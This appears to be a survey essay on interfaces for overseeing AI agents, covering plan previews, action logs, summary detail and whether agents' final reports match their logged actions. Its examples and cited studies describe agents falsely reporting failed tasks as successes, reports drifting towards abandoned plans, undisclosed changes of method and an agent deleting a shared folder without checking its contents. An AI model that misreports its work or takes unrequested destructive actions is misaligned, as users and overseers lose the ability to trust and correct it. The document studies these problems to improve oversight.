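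People seem better at spotting a step that conflicts with their preferences than at spotting a factual error, at least judging by the edits in Magentic-UI. Stating a preference can even prevent a mistake the user does not know about. Someone who replaces "email the team" with the names of the current team members removes the agent's reason to use last year's contacts file. A user who adds "do not delete anything" protects the photos without knowing about the second folder. The four premises do not cover this benefit of previews, because the user does not need to see the harmful step.

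That protection depends on the agent incorporating the edit. Three of the twelve people who used Magentic-UI were disappointed that it had not included their changes to the plan, and one of them complained that it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four others found that it followed plans faithfully, so the failure was not general. In AMBIPOM, manual edits change the graph exactly as the user specifies, but an agent still has to interpret the words in each box. A model may not follow an instruction such as "Do not delete anything", but a rule in the harness that blocks deletions works whatever the model does.

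An agent can still execute a correct plan incorrectly. He, Demartini and Gadiraju examined 717 tasks with a top-rated plan and found wrong results in 235 of them, about a third. In nearly half of these failures, the assistant chose the right action but gave it a wrong argument, such as a wrong date or itinerary. Almost all the others occurred because the assistant could not produce a valid action. The plan for the trip to Japan had a step where the user would choose between routes. In the groups where users were not involved in execution, the assistant chose a route itself, usually the wrong one. An agent may also abandon a plan altogether.

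A preview could even make supervision worse, because a user who knows the plan can watch the run less closely. Mozannar and colleagues count this as a benefit, which is reasonable if the plan covers the important actions. In the folder task, though, the user would be paying less attention when the agent deletes the photos.

The case for previews is therefore strongest when the user has a preference or rule to add and the agent reliably follows it. Chen and colleagues' 48-person comparison suggests that limiting what the agent attempts may also help more than relying on people to catch mistakes later. A plan shown before the run offers little protection against a specific deletion that the agent decides on midway.

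### When the plan changes

A plan can change because the user edits it or because the agent meets an obstacle. If the interface replaces the old list with a new one, the user has to spot the differences from memory. Suppose the agent in the folder task finds the budget spreadsheet locked. It proposes a new plan that puts the figures in a separate file and also changes "email the team" to "email the project contacts". The user is thinking about the spreadsheet, so they could easily approve the new plan without noticing that the email now goes to different people.

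Three participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted changes to the plan to be more visible. Some users of Cocoa wanted to keep the old steps when the system replaced them, because the results were still useful. AMBIPOM posts a short summary after each revision, with the names of the boxes it added or removed. He, Kim and colleagues recommend also showing a proposed change on the graph before it takes effect, with a warning if the new part does not connect properly to the rest.

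There are two obvious ways to produce such a comparison. The model can write its revision as a list of edits, which the user can inspect one by one. In He, Kim and colleagues' test of this approach, 53 of 250 revisions failed because they contained an invalid edit, and the repaired plans gave the right answer in only 55% of cases. Alternatively, the model can write a whole new plan, and ordinary software can compare it with the old one, as a diff does for code. This would keep the quality of a complete rewrite and still show the user any step that changed unexpectedly.

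A visible comparison might also reduce the number of questions. Three Magentic-UI participants found it excessive to request a change and then have to approve the plan that included it. The interface could ask for approval only when the plan has changed in ways the user didn't request. These studies did not test whether people would notice such changes if the interface marked them.

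## Action logs and live views

The harness can write an entry in an action log, which many papers call a trace, whenever it executes an action. The log can therefore include the deletion of "Site photos (2)", which a plan preview could not include because the agent had not yet chosen the folder. Some interfaces display the entries as they arrive, and others after the run.

### What an entry should hold

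The harness already has the time, tool, arguments and result of each action, but users want to know more. Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands and change files on its user's computer. Participants wanted to know what the agent had touched, what had led to each action and which changes remained afterwards. One asked for "a summary of what is still there now".

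With those fields added, the entry for action 5 in the folder task could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Time | 14:07:32, took 0.4 seconds |
| Tool | Delete folder |
| Arguments | "Site photos (2)" in the shared project folder |
| Result | Success |
| Resource touched | One folder of 46 pictures that the whole team shares |
| Permission used | The user's account, under a general permission to change files here; no approval prompt |
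| Trigger | The request to tidy the folder, and the matching file names from action 2 |
| Lasting effect | The folder is gone for everyone; the drive keeps a copy for thirty days |

The last row shows how long the user has to reverse the deletion. The trigger is the hardest field to fill, because the harness can record the order of the actions but not why the model chose them. Recording the trigger also helps with security. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) points out that without a record of what influenced the agent, it is hard to tell afterwards whether an attacker's hidden instructions or an ordinary mistake caused an action.

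A log can list every action and still be nearly useless if its entries leave out necessary details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes two measures: the share of important actions that appear in the log, and the share of necessary fields recorded for each one. The entry "Deleted a folder: success" counts fully towards the first measure, but the user cannot tell from it which folder was deleted. If the log does not record approvals, nobody can work out from it whether the user allowed the deletion, however many entries it has.

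Failed attempts belong in the log too. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. A log with only the final email would make the run look uneventful. Readers also need to know whether the log is complete. In the folder task, the best evidence of the mistake is that the agent never opened a photo before deleting the folder. A log that shows no photos being opened proves this only if the harness records every read.

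Recording an agent's actions takes much less time than reading the record. In one study, software checked each action before execution and wrote a tamper-evident record, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

### Four kinds of display

Interfaces present the same record in four main ways, which suit different questions.

| Display | Question it answers best | What it shows in the folder task |
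| --- | --- | --- |
| Live view | What is happening now? | The second photo folder disappears from the screen |
| Text list | What happened while I was away? | Twelve lines, with the deletion on the fifth |
| Replay with screenshots | What happened while I was away, and what did the screen look like? | Both photo folders, just before the deletion |
| Graph of branches and subagents | What caused this result? | An arrow from the comparison of file names to the deletion |

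Many systems combine action logs and live views. In Magentic-UI, an icon beside a text step opens the matching screenshot. *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing agents in simulated apps, has a timeline where developers can jump back to an event, edit it and replay the run from there. *Graph of Trace* (2026) describes a graph that grows as the agent works, with an average delay of 1.6 seconds. Experts gave it 4.43 out of 5 for how easy the agent's behaviour was to interpret, but such ratings do not show that the experts would have caught a mistake.

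### Redirecting and forking a run

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for people who run several agents at once. Each agent has a desk in a pixel-art office. The user can open a desk to see an activity feed that separates the model's reasoning from its tool calls and their results, a timeline of how long each part took, a view of the commands, and a technical log of every query to the model. If the agent delegates work to subagents, they appear as small figures beside its desk, with their own logs.

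The user can type a message to interrupt the agent's current turn and redirect it. They can also edit the task description, which the agent reviews after its current turn. A second model can audit the work by turning the task into a list of criteria and checking the log and files against them. If something is missing, the second model sends the agent back to finish.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, which gives the user finer control over where to intervene. VibeTrace runs on top of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and records each action with its output, time and resulting state. The screen shows the conversation beside a graph made up of cards for subtasks or subagents. Within a card, each action is an icon with arrows to the actions that follow from it. Failed actions are red. An icon's size and opacity indicate how long the action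 took and how much text the model processed, and clicking the icon opens the full record.

One user asked the agent to compare two interface techniques and present the result as a web page. The graph showed two subagents working in parallel, with three red icons in the second branch. The first icon marked a web search that had hit a usage limit, but later searches worked, so this did no harm. The other two marked failed attempts to save notes. The user then opened the agent's closing summary and learned that the agent had never produced the page because it had no tool for writing files.

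To fork a run, the user selects an earlier action and gives a new instruction. The agent continues from that point in a new branch, keeping its earlier work, and the old branch stays visible in grey. In one example, an agent built a meal-suggestion app in a visual style the user disliked. The user forked the run just before the agent started building and told it to agree on the design with them first. The agent then asked several questions about style, and the user did not have to explain the app's features again.

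In the folder task, the user could fork the run before action 5 and write "compare the pictures themselves first". The new instruction would change what the agent does next, but forking would not restore the folder unless a copy had been saved.

The user would also have to find action 5, and VibeTrace's graph would not help much. The deletion succeeded, so its icon would not be red. It was quick and involved little text, so the icon would probably be small and faint. A filter for slow or expensive steps would hide it.

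### A list of what changed

AgentTrace, Peng and Li's prototype, gives more prominence to lasting changes. It has five linked views:

- a timeline that groups small actions into readable steps
- a map of the files, programs, accounts and connections the agent touched
- a history of the permissions it used
- a view that links each action to its trigger
- a list of changes that remain after the run

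In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents wanted more transparency about the agent's activity. One participant imagined a map of the file system that showed "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw".

In the folder task, the list of remaining changes would omit the five read-only actions and include the missing photo folder. AgentTrace is a mock-up for inspecting a finished run, so the user cannot redirect or fork the agent from it. The list can help the user decide what to inspect or reverse, but the user has to carry out those steps.

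### What the evaluations measured

All three systems did better than a plainer display in small experiments.

| System | Participants | Compared with | Correct answers | Other result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentGUI | 8 | The standard dashboard of Hermes, an open-source agent | 80% to 93% | 145 to 90 seconds per question |
| VibeTrace | 20 | OpenCode's own text display | 76% to 95% | 99.7 to 44.0 seconds per question |
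| AgentTrace | 12 | A chat-style summary with a simplified log | 61% to 85% | 2.1 to 3.8 of 5 planted risky actions found |

The AgentGUI experiment measured how well people look things up. Participants answered questions about how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced, and the quiz included directions to the relevant information. Part of the accuracy gain came from one low score of 50% with the older dashboard. In one of the four runs, the agent broke its instructions by writing answers to practice questions into its final product. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many participants noticed this unprompted.

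VibeTrace's multiple-choice questions came closer to testing error detection, since participants had to locate an error or find its cause in some of them. But those questions also revealed that there was an error to find.

Only the AgentTrace experiment measured how many planted actions participants noticed, such as a change to the command-line settings or a program left running in the background. With the simpler display, participants often noticed that the agent had installed software but missed these subtler changes. Even with AgentTrace, they missed about a quarter of them, although they knew their job was to look for risks.

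The gain may depend partly on highlighting. AgentTrace's timeline can highlight changes to command-line settings, system-wide installations and newly opened network ports, and the planted actions included all three. Highlighting would not help users notice unexpected kinds of unwanted actions. Peng and Li also did not report how many harmless actions participants flagged, so some of the improvement could come from participants being more willing to flag any action.

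The other results from users are mostly opinions. Participants found AgentGUI less demanding and less frustrating than the dashboard, and eight experienced users gave VibeTrace 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. AgentTrace raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.6 to 5.9 out of 7. It also raised a score for "calibrated trust", but this was also a self-rating and did not compare trust with how well the agent had behaved.

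It is less clear whether redirecting or forking a run leads to better work. Zhao and colleagues found that the automated audit raised the share of deliverables that one small model completed from 44% to 78%, but they did not test people steering a live run. Yan and colleagues simulated user corrections in their benchmark and reported human forks only as individual cases.

### Too long to watch, too short to leave

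The experiments gave participants time to study a log, but real users often have only a minute or two while the agent works. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied how users spend that time. They first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily and whose waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes.

Participants could not predict how long a wait would last. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like a waste of time. Eleven switched to other work and seven to their phones or social media, where some stayed longer than they meant to. They still had to supervise the agent while doing other things, because it might finish, get stuck or need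 an answer at any moment.

The logs did not make watching the agent more worthwhile. Participants mostly found them too dense to follow, and even when they read carefully, they did not reliably find the important decisions or errors. When they spotted a questionable decision, they still had to work out an alternative. One participant without a technical background could not evaluate the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it."

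The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that picks out decisions the user's request had left open. If someone asks for an app to plan a shared meal, for example, Sidecar might point out the formula the agent chose for calculating the number of dishes. The user can discuss the decision in the panel without changing the agent's work.

Sixteen people made short videos or small web tools with and without Sidecar. Across 119 waits, they spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. Six said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. Sidecar also made the work more mentally demanding, with the median rating rising from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Many participants paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code.

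The share of time participants spent on other tabs is only a rough measure of attention, since one participant kept the agent on screen while using a phone. The researchers also did not plant any faults, so the study cannot show how many unwanted decisions people missed.

### Knowing what to look for

A log is most useful to someone who already suspects a problem. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people searched 25 agent runs for specified patterns, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. Users at work rarely have such precise instructions. The experienced users of VibeTrace tended to look up particular steps rather than monitor everything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. A participant in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of people who build multi-agent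 systems, said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong.

In the folder task, the agent reports success, so the user has little reason to open the log. If a colleague asks about the missing pictures a week later, the user can search the log for "Site photos", find action 5 in seconds and restore the folder. If an outsider replies to the email, the user can use the log to find out how it reached them, but it is too late to stop the email from being sent.

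Software can also search the log before anyone suspects a problem. If each entry records the action's lasting effect, the interface can list only the actions that deleted something or sent it to other people. This reduces the twelve actions to the two unwanted ones. The user would still need to see why the deletion was wrong, so its entry should link to action 2 and show that the agent opened none of the pictures. AgentTrace has a view for such links, though some participants found it less intuitive than the other views.

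A rule like this finds only the kinds of problems its designer thought of. It would leave out action 4, for instance, so the user would get no hint that moving the old drafts had broken the links in a colleague's document.

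## How much detail to show

Designers of a log have to decide how much of the record to show the user at once. This level of detail depends on three choices. The first is whether to give each action its own line or merge several into one. The second is how much to include on each line, such as whether to show only the name of a deleted folder or also the number of files in it. The third is whether to describe the process (the steps the agent took) or the outcome (what has changed or what answer the agent reached).

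How much detail to show is a separate choice from whether to describe the process or the outcome. "Compared and cleaned up the photo folders" and "'Site photos (2)', with 46 pictures, no longer exists" are about equally long, but only the second, which describes the outcome, reveals the deletion.

### The folder task at four levels

The table shows the twelve actions as raw tool calls and as one plain line each.

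| No. | Level 1: raw tool calls | Level 2: one line per action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `list_folder("Project")` | Looked through the shared folder |
| 2 | `list_names("Site photos", "Site photos (2)")` | Compared the two photo folders |
| 3 | `create_folder("Archive")` | Created an archive folder |
| 4 | `move_files([31 files], "Archive")` | Moved 31 old drafts to the archive |
| 5 | `delete_folder("Site photos (2)")` | Deleted the duplicate photo folder |
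| 6 | `rename_files([4 files])` | Renamed four files |
| 7 | `open_sheet("Budget")` | Opened the budget |
| 8 | `read_files("Invoices/September")` | Read the September invoices |
| 9 | `write_cells("Budget", [6 values])` | Entered the invoice amounts |
| 10 | `open_file("Team contacts")` | Looked up the team's addresses |
| 11 | `create_draft("Summary")` | Drafted the summary |
| 12 | `send_email("Summary", [9 addresses])` | Sent the summary to the team |

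Level 3 merges the actions under the three parts of the request:

- Tidied the folder by archiving old drafts, removing duplicates and renaming files.
- Added the September invoices to the budget.
- Emailed the summary to the team.

Level 4 is a single sentence about the outcome: "The folder is tidy, the budget is up to date and the team has the summary."

Each level after the first shows less about the deletion. Level 2 still includes it, but "Compared the two photo folders" no longer shows that the agent compared only names, and "duplicate" presents the agent's guess as a fact. At level 3 the user can't tell that a whole folder is gone, and level 4 omits the deletion. Level 1 keeps everything, but a real log would print all 31 file names at action 4, so the important line would come just after a long block of unimportant text.

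If the agent's own model writes the summaries, they will be based on the same mistaken assumption that led to the deletion. A shorter summary then gives the user less information to check that assumption against.

### Errors in a complete log

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, ran three studies of this problem. The participants in each were twelve employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The first study used Magentic-UI's normal display of steps, summaries and screenshots.

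Participants working with the agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the list of tuna recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium prices in ten of twelve. These figures count wrong results, not all of which were missed errors. One participant saw that a recipe was missing but decided that five were "probably good enough".

The aquarium task shows that a small step can decide the result. Participants asked how much a family would save with annual passes. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right time.

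Nine of the twelve participants complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long or repetitive. Many read the final answer first and looked at the steps only if something seemed wrong. This saves time, but someone who skips the steps may not notice that a price in the answer is only an estimate.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to supporting screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged finished answers and could open the full log at any time.

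| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The specification looks best, but each display had its own three questions, and the specification's may have been easier to judge. Participants may also have done better with it because they checked more. They spent about a third longer on it and opened the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display.

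When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But most wrong answers also come from a reasonable-looking process. If 95% of correct runs and 90% of incorrect runs look sensible in outline, someone who starts out 70% sure of an answer should be only about 71% sure after seeing a sensible outline. Someone who becomes much more confident than that is giving the outline too much weight.

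An outline can still reveal a missing step. One participant found an error because the flowchart had no check that the author of a hiking review had a child, which the question required. But an outline is less useful when the agent did a step badly. "List the folders, compare them, delete the duplicate" describes what a careful person would do, so it doesn't show that the agent made a mistake in how it compared the folders.

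Supporting evidence could reassure people in the same way. Some participants accepted wrong answers because they saw a screenshot for each point they could think of. Others did not open all the screenshots, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

### Requirements and assumptions

A list of requirements starts from what the user asked for. It can therefore include a condition that the agent never checked, which a list of actions would leave out. A list of assumptions shows where the agent filled a gap in the request and reminds the user that it could have chosen differently. For the folder task, the two lists might include:

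| Type | Entry | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement | The old drafts are in the archive | Met |
| Requirement | The agent removed only duplicates | Met, according to the agent |
| Assumption | Folders with the same file names hold the same pictures | |
| Assumption | "Team contacts" lists the current team | |

Showing the assumptions would help the user most here. Someone who knows about the colleague's measurements could recognise the first assumption as false without reading any tool calls.

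In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added such lists to the full log and linked each entry to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with a plainer log. Half the answers were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web.

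The last column below gives the difference in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

| Measure | Plain log | New display | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed it, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

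The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected with the plain log. The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, with either display.

The results for time and confidence are uncertain too. The interval for time includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the 22 missed errors were independent, although they came from at most twelve people.

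Still, the confidence ratings are worrying. With the plain log, people were less confident on average when they accepted a wrong answer (3.6) than when they accepted a right one (5.1), so low confidence was a useful warning of a possible error. With the new display, the averages were 4.8 for wrong answers and 4.7 for right ones. If this holds up in a larger study, the display removed that warning.

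The green check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers assigned them by hand from the agent's log, so a requirement got a green mark if the agent had recorded it as met, even wrongly. In the folder task, "The agent removed only duplicates" would get one too. The mark looks like the result of a check but only repeats the agent's claim, and agents sometimes report success falsely. A check mark would be stronger evidence if ordinary software had compared the pictures.

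The assumptions have a similar weakness. People wrote them for the study, but in a real product a model would have to identify its own guesses. A model that treats matching names as proof that two folders are the same may not list this as an assumption. Two participants did suspect that something was missing when the list was short or empty.

The studies may also overstate how carefully people check. Many participants in the third study used the web to do the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Their doing so may also have reduced the difference between displays. Participants often checked parts with clear-cut answers, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

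### Action, reason and expected result

Military researchers faced a similar problem with robots and unmanned vehicles. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts the information an operator might need into three levels. The levels build on a theory in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together, and predict what will happen next. Each level is a kind of information that can be presented briefly or in detail.

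| Level | What the operator learns | Example for action 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | It is about to delete "Site photos (2)" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the limits it considered | The file names match those in "Site photos" |
| 3 | The expected result and how uncertain it is | 46 pictures will disappear, and some may have no other copy |

An operator may not need all three. When time is short, the proposed action and its expected result may be enough. Chen and colleagues also say that more information should reduce trust when it reveals that an agent is unreliable.

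In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues tested the model with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reports how often participants made the right choice:

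| What the display showed | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan | 76% | 55% |
| The plan and the reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasoning and the uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Participants also accepted more of the correct advice, so they had not simply become more suspicious. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit, these averages give a d′ of about 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1. The extra information did not slow participants down or increase their workload. The notes on uncertainty gave participants something specific to consider before they accepted the plan, such as the unknown effect of fog on speed.

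Another series of experiments shows that extra information can also do harm. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had people supervise a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes. The suggestions were right 66% of the time, according to *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, which describes the same kind of task. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions. When the display also showed how old that information was, the benefit disappeared.

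The addition was only a few words long, so its length is unlikely to explain this. Participants had no clear way to tell whether an hour-old report was still accurate. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, used eye movements to look for a cause. They concluded that people who weren't given the agent's reasons were probably complacent, while those given the most information were more likely overwhelmed. The two problems may look the same to a user, but complacency calls for more information, while overload calls for less or clearer information.

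The effect of an agent's reasons also depends on what else the operator can see. In a second convoy experiment, participants received information about both the current route and the suggested one, and the agent's reasons made little difference to complacency. Differences between participants seemed to matter more. For the folder task, this suggests that showing a few photos from each folder might help at least as much as explaining why the agent wants to delete one of the folders.

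Bhaskara reviewed five such studies and found that showing reasons generally improved performance, but that the most detailed display was not always the best. The findings on trust and ease of use were inconsistent. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a later survey, notes that more transparency increased workload and slowed decisions in some conditions.

These experiments support giving reasons more strongly than the Microsoft studies do, but they made the task easier. Participants knew exactly when they had to decide, and the agent was wrong about a third of the time. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the supporting information was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, whereas a language model's explanation of its own action may not be.

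### When coding agents show less

Makers of coding agents often change how much detail they show, and some users notice at once. In early 2026, Claude Code began replacing the names of the files it read with a count such as "Read 3 files". Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, explained that users could still see full file paths in verbose mode, which Anthropic had reworked to hide other details behind a keyboard shortcut.

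Some users objected. One wrote that they had often used the file names to decide when to interrupt the agent and give it more context, which saved thousands of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Others found the output of verbose mode far too long and lost their place when they switched to it. A user with a screen reader had a more serious problem. Sighted users can skim a long output, but a screen reader either speaks a line or does not, so this user had to choose between too little information and far too much.

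In the folder task, a count such as "Read 1 file" would hide both reads that led to the mistakes. A user who saw "Team contacts" at action 10 might remember that the file was old.

Anthropic later turned off summaries of the model's reasoning by default in interactive sessions, though a setting restores them. Its change log also lists a smaller cut, to messages about finished background scripts. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that some developers at workshops in London felt pushed out of programming and complained that new versions no longer showed the model's reasoning as it ran.

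In August 2026, the newsletter The Daily Claude reported the opposite complaint. Experienced developers said they skipped answers from Claude Opus 5 because the answers contained so much filler and self-correction. The two complaints are compatible, since the developers who missed file names wanted short facts about actions, while those who skipped the answers had too much of the model's prose. An interface could show more of these facts and less prose.

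Public complaints come from the people who care most, so they do not show what most users prefer. They also do not show whether either change made users miss more unwanted actions.

### Fixed, expandable and risk-based detail

A fixed level of detail is easy to learn, and a missing entry always means the same thing. But one level rarely suits every user or purpose.

Expandable detail starts with a summary and lets the user open the full record. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study asked for this kind of overview. But a user is unlikely to open a line such as "Removed duplicates", because it sounds like good news.

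People may also open the details less often over time. Participants in the AMBIPOM study checked less as the session went on. He et al. found that participants' trust in the model's help averaged 5.5 out of 7 during the task, compared with 3.6 for language models in general before it.

Risk-based detail gives more space to actions that could do more harm but, unlike a filter, still mentions the rest. The display for the folder task could still have three lines:

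- Made ten routine changes and checks, including moving 31 drafts and entering six amounts.
- Deleted "Site photos (2)", a shared folder of 46 pictures. Its file names matched another folder's, but the agent did not open the pictures.
- Sent the summary to nine addresses, two of them outside the company. They came from a contacts file last updated a year ago.

This is about as easy to scan as the level 3 summary, but most of the text now concerns the two unwanted actions.

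The main difficulty is deciding which actions are risky. If the model decides, it may treat the deletion as routine for the same reason it deleted the folder. Fixed rules in the harness are safer for obvious cases such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, but less useful when the harm depends on the content. A wrong amount in the budget may do more harm than a deleted draft, but the tool call that enters it looks the same as one that enters the right amount.

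Detail can also vary with the user. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) proposes adjusting transparency during the work in response to a person's trust. For a coding agent, that might mean showing more evidence to someone who has approved twenty actions in a row without opening any details. But these adjustments would make the display less predictable, and the user might not know whether a detail is missing because nothing happened or because the software left it out.

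Of these options, risk-based detail with the full log one click away seems the most promising for catching unwanted actions. The evidence for this is indirect, since none of these experiments compared risk-based detail with a fixed level of detail. A fair test would give both displays the same number of words and include harmful actions that count as routine under the rules.

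## Whether an agent's own account matches what it did

The final report is often the first thing users read. In the folder task, it is right about the budget but wrong about the duplicates and who received the summary.

### Recorded events and narration

The harness logs a tool call because it has executed that call. Plans, comments between steps and final reports are narration written by the model. Interfaces often mix logged calls and narration in one list, although they are evidence of different things.

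| What the user sees | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool call: "Delete Site photos (2)" | The harness recorded the model's request | The agent asked for this deletion |
| Result: "Success" | The tool returned it | The folder is gone |
| Step comment: "Removing the duplicate folder" | The model wrote it | The model called the folder a duplicate |
| Ticked task: "Remove duplicates" | The model ticked it, and the harness recorded the tick | The model marked the task as done |
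| Final report: "I removed duplicates" | The model wrote it | The model gave this account |

A ticked item on an agent's task list is the easiest to misread, because the model can tick it whether or not the work is finished. Recorded results can also mean less than they seem to. For example, "success" from an email tool may only mean that the mail server accepted the message.

An agent's account can mislead users without any intent to deceive. A short message has to leave out most of a long run. It may also use a softer word, such as "tidied" for "deleted", or repeat an earlier mistake, such as calling a second photo folder a duplicate when it isn't.

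### How much a final report leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares agents' narration with recorded events in 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. The researchers had a language model split each final report into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one action. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

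That figure makes the reports look worse than they are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions, even if one of them correctly summarized twenty edits.

The researchers also gave a model only the final report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running commands. Its lists averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented actions. The test involved no human readers, so the score only roughly indicates what a person would work out from the report.

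A report that leaves out many of the agent's actions is a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where the developer did so, the report left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

### Five kinds of mismatch

Reports can depart from the work in at least five ways. The examples are variations on the folder task.

| Mismatch | Example |
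| --- | --- |
| An abandoned plan | The agent planned to compare the pictures, compared only their names, and does not mention the change |
| A dropped requirement | The user asked to see any folder before its deletion, but the agent deletes one and leaves this out |
| A changed method or metric | One invoice will not open, so the agent enters last month's amount as if it came from the invoice |
| A failure reported as success | The budget fails to save, but the agent reports that it is up to date |
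| A harmful action left out | The agent reads a note that the second folder holds the only measurements, deletes it anyway, and reports that the folder is tidy |

It is normal for agents to abandon some planned steps. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps, and developers were no more likely to correct the code when the agent had strayed further from its plan. Straying becomes a problem when the final report describes what the agent planned instead of what it did.

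The researchers measured this with a score that compares the order of actions in the report with the order in the plan and in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read, edit and test. It reads, edits and edits again, but reports that it read, edited and tested. All three reported steps match the plan and two match the log, so the score is 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

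The median score across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But in a regression, the estimated difference in score between following a plan completely and not following it at all was 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1. Reports therefore seem to drift towards the plan when the agent abandons it. The method could account for some of this drift, because the software classified plans and reports by their wording but log entries mainly by the tool used. If it misread the same wording in the plan and the report, the log would appear to differ from both. The researchers could not tell why the drift occurs. Models may have learned to tell coherent stories, or they may use the plan as a starting point for the report.

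A change of method can be harder to notice than a change of plan, because the report's description of the method may still be accurate. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Codex compared a new search method with an older one on 24 problems. When the usual way of running the experiment failed, Codex switched to a fallback. It disclosed the switch and reported that it had used the same random seed, the number that starts a sequence of random choices. But the fallback ran one random sequence through all 24 problems, while the original comparison had started a separate sequence for each. The new method still won after a corrected rerun, but nobody could have known that from the first report.

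At least one computer-use agent reported most of its failures as successes. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran the agent on 361 desktop tasks. It failed 71 of them and claimed success in 64 of those (90%). In 61 of the 64, it acknowledged no obstacle. Of the other seven failed runs, six reached the step limit and a content filter stopped one, so the agent never declared a failure itself. In one failed run, it wrote in its reasoning, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", but marked the task as done anyway.

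Kumar and colleagues tested one system on one benchmark and counted partly completed tasks as failures. The agent's claims of success were right in 267 of 331 cases (80.7%), but it succeeded in 80.3% of all tasks, so a claim of success gave readers almost no information about whether that particular task had worked. They found no evidence of strategic deception. A separate stage, using the same model, checked feasibility before the work began and correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks. The model could therefore recognise some impossible tasks when the system required a decision at the start.

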